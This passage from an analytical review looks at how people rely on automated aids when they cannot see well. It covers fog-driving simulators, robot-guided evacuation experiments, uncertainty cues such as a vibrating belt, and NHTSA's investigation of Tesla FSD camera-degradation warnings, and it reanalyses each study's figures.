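When the speed of the car ahead varied, participants in fog followed it at an average distance of about 30 metres with or without automation. Automation may have affected their steering, though. Participants using it had one task fewer, but they steered less actively and their position in the lane varied more (a standard deviation of 34 centimetres instead of 27), perhaps because they were less alert.

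These results suggest that drivers might overrule a cruise control system in fog even if its sensors work perfectly. The Delft road study set the gap to 1.8 seconds, which is 40 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. In fog this thick, the car ahead would be out of sight at that distance. A driver might accelerate to bring it back into view because it helps them see where to steer, rather than because they distrust the system. Saffarian and colleagues did not test this, because participants couldn't choose whether to use the automation.

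### Whether following closely is a mistake

Saffarian and colleagues argue that staying close to the car ahead in fog is not irrational, since it makes steering easier and helps drivers notice when that car changes speed. They recommend that drivers slow down instead of leaving a larger gap.

Slowing down matters in fog this thick because a driver travelling at 80 kilometres an hour can see only 35 metres ahead but needs about 53 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, assuming a one-second reaction and hard braking of 8 metres per second squared. At 40 kilometres an hour, the driver needs about 19 metres. One participant slowed to about 40 so that he could stop safely, but the researchers excluded his drive from the analysis because he had fallen kilometres behind the car he was supposed to follow.

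A driver who uses the car ahead as a guide is relying on someone driving in the same fog. In the simulator, that car always stayed in the exact centre of its lane, so following it was safer than it would be on a real road. A real driver may drift or brake suddenly, and a follower 26 metres behind at 80 kilometres an hour would have about 1.2 seconds to react.

### Deciding whether to trust the car in busier scenes

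In *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* (2026), Ding, Hu and colleagues showed 30 people at Beihang University in Beijing videos of an automated car approaching a broken-down vehicle. Each video stopped, and participants had six seconds to press a button for "trust" or "distrust". They then saw whether the car completed the manoeuvre.

Each participant made 240 decisions, for a total of 7,200. The car succeeded in 90%, 70% or 50% of trials, depending on the block, and participants had to learn how reliable it was from the results. The trials also had five levels of difficulty, which varied the weather, the traffic and the manoeuvre.

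Ding and colleagues analysed the choices with a drift-diffusion model, which represents a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at a point *z* between two boundaries, 0 for distrust and *a* for trust. It moves towards one of them at an average rate *v*, called the drift rate, while random variation pushes it back and forth. The person decides when it reaches either boundary. The probability of eventually choosing trust is:

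P(trust) = (1 − e^(−2*vz*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*))

For example, at the third level of difficulty with 70% reliability, *v* is 0.595, *a* is 2.14 and *z* is 1.10, so the probability of trust is 79%. Applying the formula to the published values for every condition gives these percentages:

| Scene | 90% reliable | 70% reliable | 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear, straight on, no other traffic | almost 100% | 90% | 67% |
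| 2. Fog and rain, lane change, two cars in the next lane | 99% | 85% | 58% |
| 3. Clear, left turn, two oncoming cars and pedestrians | 98% | 79% | 51% |
| 4. Fog and rain, otherwise the same as scene 3 | almost 100% | 79% | 49% |
| 5. Fog and rain, as scene 4 with a lane change and two more cars | 99% | 74% | 39% |

Participants nearly always trusted the car when it was 90% reliable, however difficult the scene, but when it was less reliable, they trusted it less in harder scenes.

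Scenes 3 and 4 differ only in the weather, and people trusted the car about equally in both. Trust fell more between scenes 4 and 5, which had the same weather but different traffic. This suggests that traffic mattered more than fog, but scene 5 also added a lane change, so it changed more than one thing at once, as the moving clouds did in Daronnat's missile game. A summary table in the paper lists scene 3 as foggy, but that would make it identical to scene 4, so the entry is probably a mistake.

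Ding and colleagues also report that difficulty had a "non-monotonic" effect, which refers to how long people took to decide, not how often they trusted the car. Decision time rose slightly from scene 1 to scene 2 and then gradually fell, but the differences were small and mostly not significant.

In the model, decision time would not simply rise with difficulty, because a strong drift towards either trust or distrust produces a quick decision and a drift near zero produces a slow one. With the 50% reliable car, the drift towards trust fell from 0.413 in scene 1 to almost zero in scenes 3 and 4, and in scene 5 it turned slightly towards distrust. If scenes became harder still, decisions should speed up again as people became more certain that the car would fail.

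### Relying less but still too much

In the Beihang experiment, participants gained ten points for trusting a car that succeeded and lost ten for trusting one that failed. They gained five points for distrusting a car that failed and none for distrusting one that succeeded. If the probability of success is *p*, trusting earns an average of 20*p* − 10 points and distrusting earns 5 − 5*p*, so trusting earns more on average only when the car has more than a 60% chance of success.

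Participants trusted the 50% reliable car about half the time, which was probably too often. They saw the outcome whichever button they pressed, so they didn't need to trust the car to learn about it. Trusting it in the easiest scene may still have been right, because Ding and colleagues had told them that the car would fail more often in harder scenes.

They give the example of a 70% reliable car that succeeds in 90% of the easiest scenes and only 50% of the hardest. If those were the real figures, participants should always have distrusted the car in scene 5, but they trusted it 74% of the time.

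Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the risk of over-trust falls as scenes become harder, unless the car is highly reliable. They calculate this risk by multiplying the probability of trust by the car's overall failure rate, which is 30% for the 70% reliable car. This puts the risk of trusting the car when it fails at 27% in scene 1 and 22% in scene 5. With the failure rates for each scene from their own example, the risk would rise from 9% to 37%. Participants became more cautious in the harder scenes, but not enough to make up for the car's extra failures.

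## A robot guide in a smoke-filled building

People leaving a burning building can't wait for the smoke to clear. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that pointed them away from the exit they knew. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including 13 who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier.

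This is good evidence that people will follow a robot guide even if it recently made a mistake. It is much weaker evidence that smoke makes them follow it, because every participant faced smoke. It is also unclear whether most of them were wrong to follow the robot.

### The first walk and the fire

The researchers recruited participants at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, paid them $10 each and did not mention an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side as it led each participant to a conference room. It went straight there for half of them, but for the others, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

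Participants then shut the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants had come into the building through this hallway, so they knew it led to an exit, and an exit sign marked the route. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing towards a different exit at the back of the building.

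### More obvious failures

After everyone had followed the robot, the researchers tried three more conditions with 16 new participants. Ten had a broken or immobilised robot, and an experimenter told some of them that it had broken down. For the other six, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and a couch partly blocking the doorway.

| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
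|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route on the first walk | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout route on the first walk | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken or immobilised robot | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointing to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figures in the third row are the totals Robinette gave R&D World minus the other rows. The dark-room figures come from Gizmodo. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, a later article (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), reports one fewer person leaving by the marked exit. If that count is right, all ten people in the third row may have followed the robot.

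Robinette and colleagues stress that most people in the dark-room condition did not leave safely the way they had come in. But four of the six also stayed out of the dark room the robot pointed to, whereas at most one of the other 36 participants failed to follow the robot. That difference is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers ran the dark-room condition after the main experiment.

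Participants could see that the dark room was a bad choice, but they could not check the back exit without walking towards it. A mistake they could see while deciding therefore put them off much more than one they remembered from the first walk. All six people in the dark-room condition said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

The earlier mistake may still have had an effect. Even if only 79% of people would follow a robot that had just got lost, all 13 people in a group would follow it about one time in 20. The main experiment therefore rules out a very large drop in the share of people who follow, but not a drop of ten or fifteen percentage points.

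### Whether following was a mistake

In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, and smoke filled the route that participants already knew, which gave them a good reason to look for another way out. In his slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner notes that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, and that many people can die where crowds block the way. He cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. A guide that sends some people to a second exit could save lives.

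Smoke can make following the robot the better choice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a participant is 99% sure that the known route is safe in clear air, but only 70% sure in smoke. A robot that took a roundabout route still reached the conference room, so the participant might give it an 80% chance of knowing a safe way out. If a wrong choice is equally bad either way, the participant should ignore the robot in clear air and follow it in smoke.

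The argument that people relied too much on the robot is stronger where an experimenter had said that it was broken. If that lowers the robot's chance of being right to 50%, the known route is better even with the smoke. The argument is strongest for the two people who went into the dark room. But nobody faced the smoke without a robot, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have done by themselves.

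A researcher was steering the robot, so the smoke did not make its job harder, as a real fire might. An autonomous robot would have to navigate the same smoke as the people behind it. If it relied on a stored map instead, it might lead people to an exit that no longer exists, as Wagner (2021) warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*.

### What participants said

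When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this answer from what they had just done. Most of those who had seen the robot make a mistake on the first walk said they had recognised it as a mistake.

Few people noticed the exit sign, and many concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues hold that a decision involves trust only if the person realises there is an alternative. By that standard, some participants may not have been trusting the robot at all, although the original paper has "overtrust" in its title.

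Participants did not find the emergency very realistic. Several explained away the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. They did report more confusion, according to Wagner's slides.

### Smoke, urgency or a convincing robot

Smoke could have made people follow the robot by hiding the way out or by making it look dangerous. Participants who no longer felt sure of finding the exit would have had more reason to accept help, as the self-confidence account predicts. Smoke may also be why so few people noticed the exit sign, but a brightly lit robot waving its arms could have distracted them even in clear air.

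Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may have narrowed people's attention to the most obvious route, the one the robot pointed to. The low realism ratings count against this, since people who don't feel in danger have less reason to panic. So do some of the team's computer experiments, including those in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), where people chose whether to use a robot guide in a virtual maze.

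Wagner and colleagues compare mazes in which participants had to escape an emergency with mazes in which they earned a bonus for speed. Participants were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot at the start in the emergency mazes. After the robot guided them badly once, the number choosing to follow it fell by 50% in the emergency mazes and 30% in the bonus mazes. Urgency seems to have made participants more careful, though a countdown on a screen is much less frightening than a smoky hallway.

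Some people in the bonus version kept using a robot they said they didn't trust because they thought it was better than no guidance. Participants in the smoke may have reasoned the same way.

Participants may also have assumed that an emergency robot would be competent in an emergency. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting may still know the fire exits, and the label on this one suggested that evacuation was its real job. Wagner (2021) reports that even adding a sign to a robot can change the results of such experiments. Robinette and colleagues could have tested this explanation by covering the label for some participants.

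Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asks whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student. Some evidence suggests that a human guide's apparent authority matters. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), 131 people had to escape a fire in a virtual metro station. Fire wardens' instructions affected which exit people chose, and the effect could depend on how much authority the wardens seemed to have as metro staff or firefighters.

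### Obeying the experimenters

Participants had agreed to take part in a study that began with following a robot. When the same robot appeared in the smoke, they may have thought that following it was still their task. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Robinette and colleagues raise this possibility, along with politeness and the trust that young students may have in technology. A reader of Schneier's blog similarly suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told participants to follow it.

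Two people stood beside a robot that was pointing into a dark room and stayed there until the researchers fetched them. Obedience would explain this, but they may just have been confused. Two other people left by the marked exit, so not all participants felt bound to follow instructions.

Only the robot's behaviour differed between conditions, so comparing them can show whether its mistakes affected people's decisions to follow it, but not why they followed it. Smoke, urgency, obedience to the experimenters and the robot's apparent competence could each have contributed in every condition.

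People sometimes go along with a robot even when no experimenter seems to be involved. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked passers-by, who did not know they were in an experiment, to let it into a locked student dormitory. People on their own let it in about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. The study makes obedience to experimenters less convincing as the whole explanation, although holding a door open is a much smaller decision than choosing an escape route.

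Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment to address the problem directly. A robot shows participants around a university building, tells them they can go anywhere and leave by any exit they see, and gives them two minutes to explore. In a second building, the robot makes two navigation errors before a gunman attacks.

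For some participants, the robot then announces that it will power down, which shows what people do without its advice. It tells the others to hide when they could escape, then tries to lead them past nearby exits towards a distant one close to the gunman. If people still follow after being told that they are free to leave, they are less likely to be doing so because they believe the study requires it. The smoke experiment lacked this unaided baseline, but the danger here is a gunman, so the design can't show how smoke affects people's behaviour.

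### An alarm without smoke

None of the 2016 conditions kept the alarm and the robot but removed the smoke. The nearest comparison is an experiment by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), who set off a smoke alarm without warning the 112 participants and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* mentions no smoke and reports that 95.28% of participants followed the robot. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers may have left six people out of the calculation.

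If the air was clear, nearly everyone will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit even without smoke. Smoke could still have some effect, but it can hardly raise a figure of 95% much. The two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Nayyar and colleagues tested groups as well as individuals and used several robots in some conditions.

Far fewer people follow robots they see on a screen. Wagner (2021) describes an experiment in which remote participants met either a robot that led them all the way to an exit or a series of stationary robots that each pointed to the next. Some also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows the percentage who followed the robots.

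| Situation | Robot leads the way | Stationary robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

The robot in the smoke also pointed the way, and all 26 people in the main experiment followed it, whereas at most 27% followed the pointing robots on screen. Smoke might account for some of that gap, as might standing next to a real robot or knowing that the experimenters were somewhere in the building. But people don't always follow physical robots. Wagner (2021) cites another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of evacuees followed one.

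The crowd's effect suggests that people rely less on a robot when they have other evidence about where to go. Participants in the smoke-filled hallway had no crowd to watch, only a sign that few of them noticed.

More recent evacuation studies have not settled what effect smoke has. Lu and colleagues varied the wardens' instructions and the behaviour of other evacuees. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) put two groups of 28 people through a virtual fire alarm to study how robots should get out of people's way, not whether people would follow them.

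A direct test would keep the alarm, the robot and the instructions the same and vary only the smoke. Detecting a fall from 95% following in smoke to 80% in clear air would take about 75 people in each group. Testing that many people with a staged fire is difficult because, as Wagner (2021) points out, word spreads quickly around a university, and researchers have only a few days before people start to expect it. Researchers could also test the dark room with and without smoke. Only two of six people went in when there was smoke, so the number could rise or fall without it.

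## Cues that stand in for the missing view

When operators can't see well enough to check an automated aid, a designer can try to supply some of the missing information. A display might mark a missile that is about to pass behind a cloud, or a vibration might signal a car approaching in fog. Such cues can describe the surroundings, show how the aid reaches its decisions, or indicate how reliable the aid is at that moment. Only the last kind bears directly on whether to rely on the aid now.

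In a later version of Daronnat's missile game, visual cues made almost no difference on average when an automated aid aimed for the players. In a driving simulator, a vibrating belt that also signalled the limits of the car's sensors doubled drivers' safety margins in fog. But it warned drivers several seconds earlier than the version without this feature, so the extra time may explain much of the improvement.

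### Six visual helpers for the missile game

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey report the game experiment, which had 180 online players in six groups of 30. Moving clouds could hide incoming missiles. An aid again steered the crosshair, while only the player could fire. This time, 30% of the missiles were going to miss the cities, so players also had to work out which ones were dangerous. The aid chose wrongly 20% of the time, either aiming at a harmless missile or ignoring a dangerous one.

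Each group had a different visual helper. Daronnat designed two to show what was present, two to show what it meant and two to show what would come next. In each pair, one helper described the situation and the other gave players instructions. The last column of the table shows, in percentage points, how each helper changed the share of dangerous missiles that players hit when they had no aiming aid.

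| Helper | What players saw | Intended purpose | Change in hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | Red triangles on missiles the aid classed as dangerous, green shapes on others | What is present (instruction) | −1 |
| Priority numbers | Numbers giving the order in which to shoot | What is present (description) | +4 |
| Threat ranking | Red squares, larger and more solid on more urgent missiles | What it means (instruction) | +7 |
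| Missile paths | Lines showing where missiles were heading | What it means (description) | +3 |
| Aid's plan | Lines joining missiles in the order the aid would aim at them | What comes next (instruction) | −9 |
| Performance graph | Current results and whether they were improving | What comes next (description) | 0 |

Some of these labels are debatable. A number giving the order in which to shoot is close to an instruction, and a missile's path shows what will come next. Daronnat did not check whether players understood the helpers as intended. When three researchers labelled the players' comments, the label they chose most often for every helper was "what is happening", and their agreement on that label was barely better than chance. The results are therefore better evidence about the individual helpers than about description and instruction in general.

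### Little change once the aid was aiming

Everyone played with no help, with the helper alone, with the aiming aid alone, and with both. This table averages Daronnat's results across the six groups. Steering time is per 120-second round, trust is on the same seven-point scale as before, and workload is out of 100.

| Session | Dangerous missiles hit | Share of hits that were on dangerous missiles | Seconds steering | Trust | Workload |
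|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 68% | 86% | 48.0 | – | 57 |
| Visual helper only | 69% | 87% | 45.3 | 4.1 | 56 |
| Aiming aid only | 86% | 80% | 19.7 | 4.7 | 49 |
| Both | 86% | 81% | 20.5 | 4.6 | 50 |

The aiming aid made a large difference and the helpers made very little. With the aid, players hit many more of the dangerous missiles but also wasted more of their hits on harmless ones, presumably because the aid sometimes aimed at them. If the helpers had improved calibration, players should have rejected more of these harmless targets, but the share of hits on dangerous missiles rose by less than one percentage point when players also had a helper.

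Players without the aiming aid did better with some helpers than with others. Daronnat writes that players did not benefit significantly on any measure, but later in the thesis describes some of the gains as significant. The reported tests don't show which statement is right, because they compare the helpers with one another, not with having no helper. The seven-point gain from the threat ranking has a standard error of about one point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

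Practice may have contributed to that gain. Daronnat and colleagues say the session without help always came first, but according to the thesis its position varied between players. If it did come first, players had more experience by the time they used a helper. But practice would not explain why one group gained seven points and another lost nine.

The evidence that the helpers changed reliance is also weak. With both forms of help, the group that saw the aid's plan steered for 16.7 seconds and the group that saw threat shapes for 23.8, which Daronnat reports as a significant difference. But much of this gap probably existed without the helpers. With only the aiming aid, the plan and graph groups together averaged 17.0 seconds, and the shapes and numbers groups averaged 22.4.

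Trust in the aiming aid fell by about half a point when players also had threat shapes, and rose by 0.4 when they could see the aid's plan. Daronnat reports no other significant difference in trust between groups than the one between these two (p = 0.0039). However, there are 15 possible pairs of groups, and multiplying the p-value by 15 to correct for this gives 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

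Even that figure is probably too favourable. The test statistic, a *U* of 1,263, is impossible for two groups of 30, where the maximum is 900. It would fit groups of 60, so the analysis seems to have counted each player's two rounds as if they came from different people. The rating is also hard to interpret, because players with both forms of help gave a single answer about whether they could trust "the agent".

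### Overload, small groups and repeated mistakes

Daronnat suggests that the helpers may have overloaded players, who already had to follow several missiles and the crosshair. The aid's plan is the most likely to have done so. Players who saw it without the aiming aid had to look past lines showing the aid's order of attack, and they hit fewer dangerous missiles. But players did not report more work with the helpers, either in that group or on average. These ratings don't support overload, but they don't rule it out either, because a questionnaire after each session could miss brief distractions.

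The groups were also small. With 30 in each, a difference between two groups would have to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to be detected reliably, or about one standard deviation after correcting for 15 pairwise comparisons. A moderately good helper could therefore easily look no better than a poor one.

Small groups are a less convincing explanation for the flat averages, because all 180 people played both with and without a helper. Comparing everyone's results in the two conditions would usually detect an average change of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Daronnat could have missed the benefit of a particular helper, but probably not a large benefit from helpers in general.

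Another possible explanation is that some helpers repeated the aid's mistakes. The threat shapes showed which missiles the aid classed as dangerous. If the aid wrongly aimed at a harmless missile, the helper would presumably mark that missile in red. The player would then have two matching signals that came from the same faulty judgement.

Missile paths gave players better evidence for checking the aid because they could follow a line and see whether it ended at a city. When this group had both the paths and the aiming aid, 82% of its hits were on dangerous missiles. With the aiming aid alone, the figure was 79% for this group and the threat-ranking group combined. Players with missile paths also steered for about three seconds longer than the two groups' average with the aiming aid alone. They may have been catching a few of the aid's errors, but Daronnat did not test this comparison. The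 threat-ranking group also steered longer, but showed less sign of choosing better targets.

Every session in the experiment had clouds, so it can't show whether the helpers were any more useful when missiles were hidden. It tests whether extra information helps when part of the scene is hidden, but not how much of the lost view that information replaces.

### A belt that signals the limits of the car's sensors

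Vibration can warn drivers in fog without drawing their eyes from the road. In *Feeling Uncertain*, Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020) tested a belt with 16 small motors around the waist. When another vehicle was on course to collide with the driver's car, the belt vibrated on the side that vehicle was approaching from. The vibration began when the collision was nine seconds away at the vehicles' current speeds, and grew stronger as that time fell.

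When the sensor data were precise, the belt vibrated at a single point that corresponded to the other vehicle's lane. When the sensors could detect only that something was ahead or behind, the vibration swept back and forth across the positions for both lanes once a second, indicating that the vehicle could be in either. It settled at one point once the sensors could identify the lane. In both cases, the strength of the vibration showed how soon a collision might happen.

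Fourteen drivers, all but one of them men, tried to keep to 120 kilometres an hour on a simulated two-lane motorway. The researchers varied what the driver could see separately from what the car's sensors could detect:

- On a foggy road, drivers could see only 33 metres, about one second's travel, but the sensors worked normally.
- In a foggy tunnel, drivers could see only 33 metres and the sensors could identify a vehicle's lane only within the same distance.
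- In light rain, drivers could see well but the sensors had the same 33-metre limit.

Drivers went through the tunnel and the rain twice. On one drive, the belt used the sweeping signal for vehicles more than 33 metres away. On the other, it stayed silent until it could identify the lane. An engineer might choose the silent version to avoid giving drivers uncertain information, but silence could then mean either that no vehicle is nearby or that one is just beyond the sensors' reliable range.

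### Safety margins and acceptance in fog

The researchers measured how close drivers came to hitting slower vehicles in their lane, using the shortest time to collision during each encounter. The warning times in the table are calculated for a driver at 120 kilometres an hour approaching a vehicle at 80.

| Conditions | Belt's signal | First warning before a collision | Average shortest time to collision |
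|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy tunnel, silent version | Lane known | About 3 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
| Foggy tunnel, sweeping version | Lane unknown at first | 9 seconds | 2.59 seconds |
| Foggy road, sensors working normally | Lane known | 9 seconds | 3.92 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, despite the small number of drivers. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a master's thesis on the same experiment, shows that drivers began to brake or change lanes earlier when the signal came earlier. The averages come from only two or three encounters per driver in each condition, after Driessen excluded some vehicles that were stationary by mistake.

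In the foggy tunnel, drivers found the sweeping version more useful and satisfying than the silent one, and reported less workload. They also looked at their mirrors more when a vehicle was approaching from behind. They said they relied heavily on the belt in fog when it gave the precise or sweeping signal, but not when it used the silent version. This reliance seems sensible because the silent version gave them little information they could not soon see for themselves.

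Driessen reports that drivers rated the sweeping signal almost as useful as the precise one, with average scores of 1.37 and 1.41 on a scale from −2 to 2. Yet their safety margin was 1.3 seconds shorter with the sweeping signal. People may welcome any warning in dense fog, so high ratings are poor evidence that they know how much precision they have lost.

The smaller margin does not necessarily mean that drivers used the sweeping signal badly. In the foggy drives, half of the slower vehicles ahead were in the left lane. A driver who knew that a vehicle was in the right lane could move left immediately, but a driver who felt the vibration sweep across both lanes might have moved into the slower vehicle's lane. Braking was safer until the driver could tell which lane the vehicle was in, though it meant slowing down for some vehicles that were not in the way.

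In the rain, where drivers could see well, they rated the sweeping version close to neutral, and it did not significantly change their workload or where they looked. They still found it more useful than the silent version, perhaps because a late warning is especially pointless when the vehicle is already in plain view. Overall, the sweeping version helped drivers when they could not see and did little harm in the rain.

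### Did drivers benefit from the uncertainty signal or the extra time?

Unlike the silent version, the sweeping version showed that the lane was uncertain. It also warned drivers about six seconds earlier, which is a long time when the vehicle ahead becomes visible only three seconds before a collision. The earlier warning could have produced most or all of the gain, even if drivers had ignored the sweep.

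A better comparison would be with a belt that gave the same nine-second warning but vibrated at a single point for a guessed lane, with no sign of uncertainty. If drivers with the sweeping version avoided more collisions or made fewer bad lane changes, the difference would come from showing the uncertainty. The experiment does show that information too imprecise for the silent version can still be useful. An engineer who suppresses every warning below a high confidence threshold may remove some that drivers could use safely.

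Most drivers seem to have understood the signal, with some help. According to Krüger and colleagues, an experimenter explained before the sweeping drives that the car was less certain about distant vehicles. Drivers noticed the sensors' limits more on these drives, which could be due to the explanation as well as the vibration. One driver told Driessen that the signal was very intuitive, but another could not tell whether the belt was deliberately conveying uncertainty or giving an unclear signal.

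The belt was also tested under easier conditions than it would face on a real road. Its sensors lost track of the lane but never of the vehicle, and its estimates of time to collision were always correct. Real sensors in fog might miss a vehicle altogether, and then neither version of the belt would give a warning. Drivers who had learned to depend on it could be in more danger than drivers without a belt.

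A belt that makes fog feel safer could also encourage people to drive faster. One participant told Driessen they would probably be tempted to. The experiment could not test this because everyone had the same target speed, which two drivers said they would never reach in such fog. The belt's benefit and the temptation to speed could both differ in ordinary driving, where collision warnings are rare.

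### Information about the world and about the aid

A cue about the surroundings, such as a missile's path or a car's direction, can reduce the need to rely on the aid's decisions, because the operator can use it to check those decisions or to act without the aid. But the cue is a poor check if its display and the aid depend on the same haze-impaired camera.

A cue about the aid's reasoning, such as the order in which it plans to aim at missiles, can make its next action easier to predict, but it does not show whether the plan is good. Daronnat cites research by Wang and colleagues in which explanations increased trust and improved a team's performance, but also led people to think they fully understood a robot's decisions when they did not. In poor visibility, a clear explanation could be especially misleading if the operator cannot check the facts behind it.

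A cue about present reliability addresses the decision more directly. The belt's sweep gave such a cue for one piece of information, the other vehicle's lane. The performance graph in the missile game came close, but it showed the combined results of the player and the aid up to that point. A falling score could mean that the aid or the player was performing worse, or that the missiles had become harder to hit.

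Krüger and colleagues describe several displays that show drivers how reliable an automated system is. In a simulator with changing weather, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars that filled as the car's confidence increased. Drivers with the display took back control faster and had better-calibrated trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used an icon of a confused face, which also improved calibration and measures of safety. These studies give more direct evidence about calibration than the belt experiment, in which drivers could not switch the belt off and the researchers did not measure whether drivers' trust in it matched its accuracy.

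The disadvantage of such displays is that drivers have to look at them. A later design by Kunze and colleagues let drivers notice changing uncertainty from the corner of their eye and signalled the highest level with a vibration. Drivers using it reported less workload and handled takeovers better than drivers who had to look directly at a display. This advantage could matter even more in fog, although drivers who briefly look away from the road may miss less when they can see almost nothing.

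A reliability cue is useful only if it changes what the operator should do. Suppose haze comes and goes, so that an aid is right 80% of the time in half of the cases and 60% of the time in the other half. An operator who is right 65% of the time in both should follow the aid in the better half and overrule it in the worse half. That operator will be right 72.5% of the time overall, compared with 70% for someone who always follows the aid. If the operator is right only 55% of the time, following the aid is better in both halves, so even a perfect reliability display would not improve accuracy.

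A falling indicator is therefore not always a reason to take over. People can also misread the number, as Spain's students seem to have done when the radar aid showed only 25% confidence.

Showing uncertainty may also change how much risk people take. In the pilot study *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), 18 participants planned routes for an underwater vehicle on a map that showed uncertainty in the depth data. The way the map represented this uncertainty affected how often they redrew their routes. But redrawing could reflect caution, confusion or a wish to improve the route, so it is not a clear measure of risk-taking.

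Participants tolerated less risk in more complex surroundings, but this doesn't show whether the way the map displayed uncertainty affected them. The study also used an AI agent, whose face varied in realism, to try to make participants doubt their performance. With so few people and so many influences, the study is weak evidence about whether drawing uncertainty on a map makes people more careful.

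## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla cars have software that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether the warning works. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the warning came immediately before the crash or not at all.

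In this case, glare, fog and dust impaired both the driver's view and Tesla's driver assistance on real roads. It shows how a driver could take the absence of a warning as a sign that the system is handling the conditions. It does not show that drivers rely on the system more when they can't see well, because crash reports leave out drives through fog that ended safely.

### How the warning should work

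The system under investigation, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways. The driver has to watch the road and correct its mistakes. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times (Krisher, 2024, *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*).

FSD observes the road only through cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and developed a degradation detector as it did so. This software is meant to recognise when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver.

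Drivers can't easily do the detector's job themselves, because they can see that the road is foggy but not how well the cameras are working. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation inside the camera housing, which can blur the camera's view while the driver sees clearly. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If that is true, FSD may see the road better than a dazzled driver does, and the driver could be right to leave it on.

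A warning also has to come early enough. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how long the detector takes to recognise poor visibility and how long FSD then takes to alert the driver. Suppose a car enters thick dust eight seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. If recognition takes three seconds and the alert another two, the driver has three seconds left. That is barely longer than the average takeover time, so a typical driver would have almost no time to brake.

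NHTSA counts only visibility problems that the car's own equipment can't overcome. Ordinary rain and darkness generally don't qualify, because the car has wipers and headlights. The case therefore adds little to the simulator findings on night driving.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes under an order that applies to all carmakers. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

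NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) first described the suspected problem as a failure by FSD to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed this to a failure to detect impaired cameras and warn the driver. The newer wording makes the driver's decision about when to stop relying on FSD more important. A car that drives badly in fog may still be fairly safe if it warns the driver early, but without a warning the driver has to make that decision alone.

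On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's opening document lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency also planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

NHTSA found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. It did not count missed impairments and late alerts separately. The difference matters to engineers, who would need to make detection more sensitive in the first case and faster in the second, but a driver is hardly better off with an alert that comes too late to act on than with none.

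Tesla's responses also led NHTSA to "additional crashes" in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording seems to apply this description only to the additional crashes, although Electrek applies it to all of them. The additional crashes may be some or all of the five that NHTSA added to the original four.

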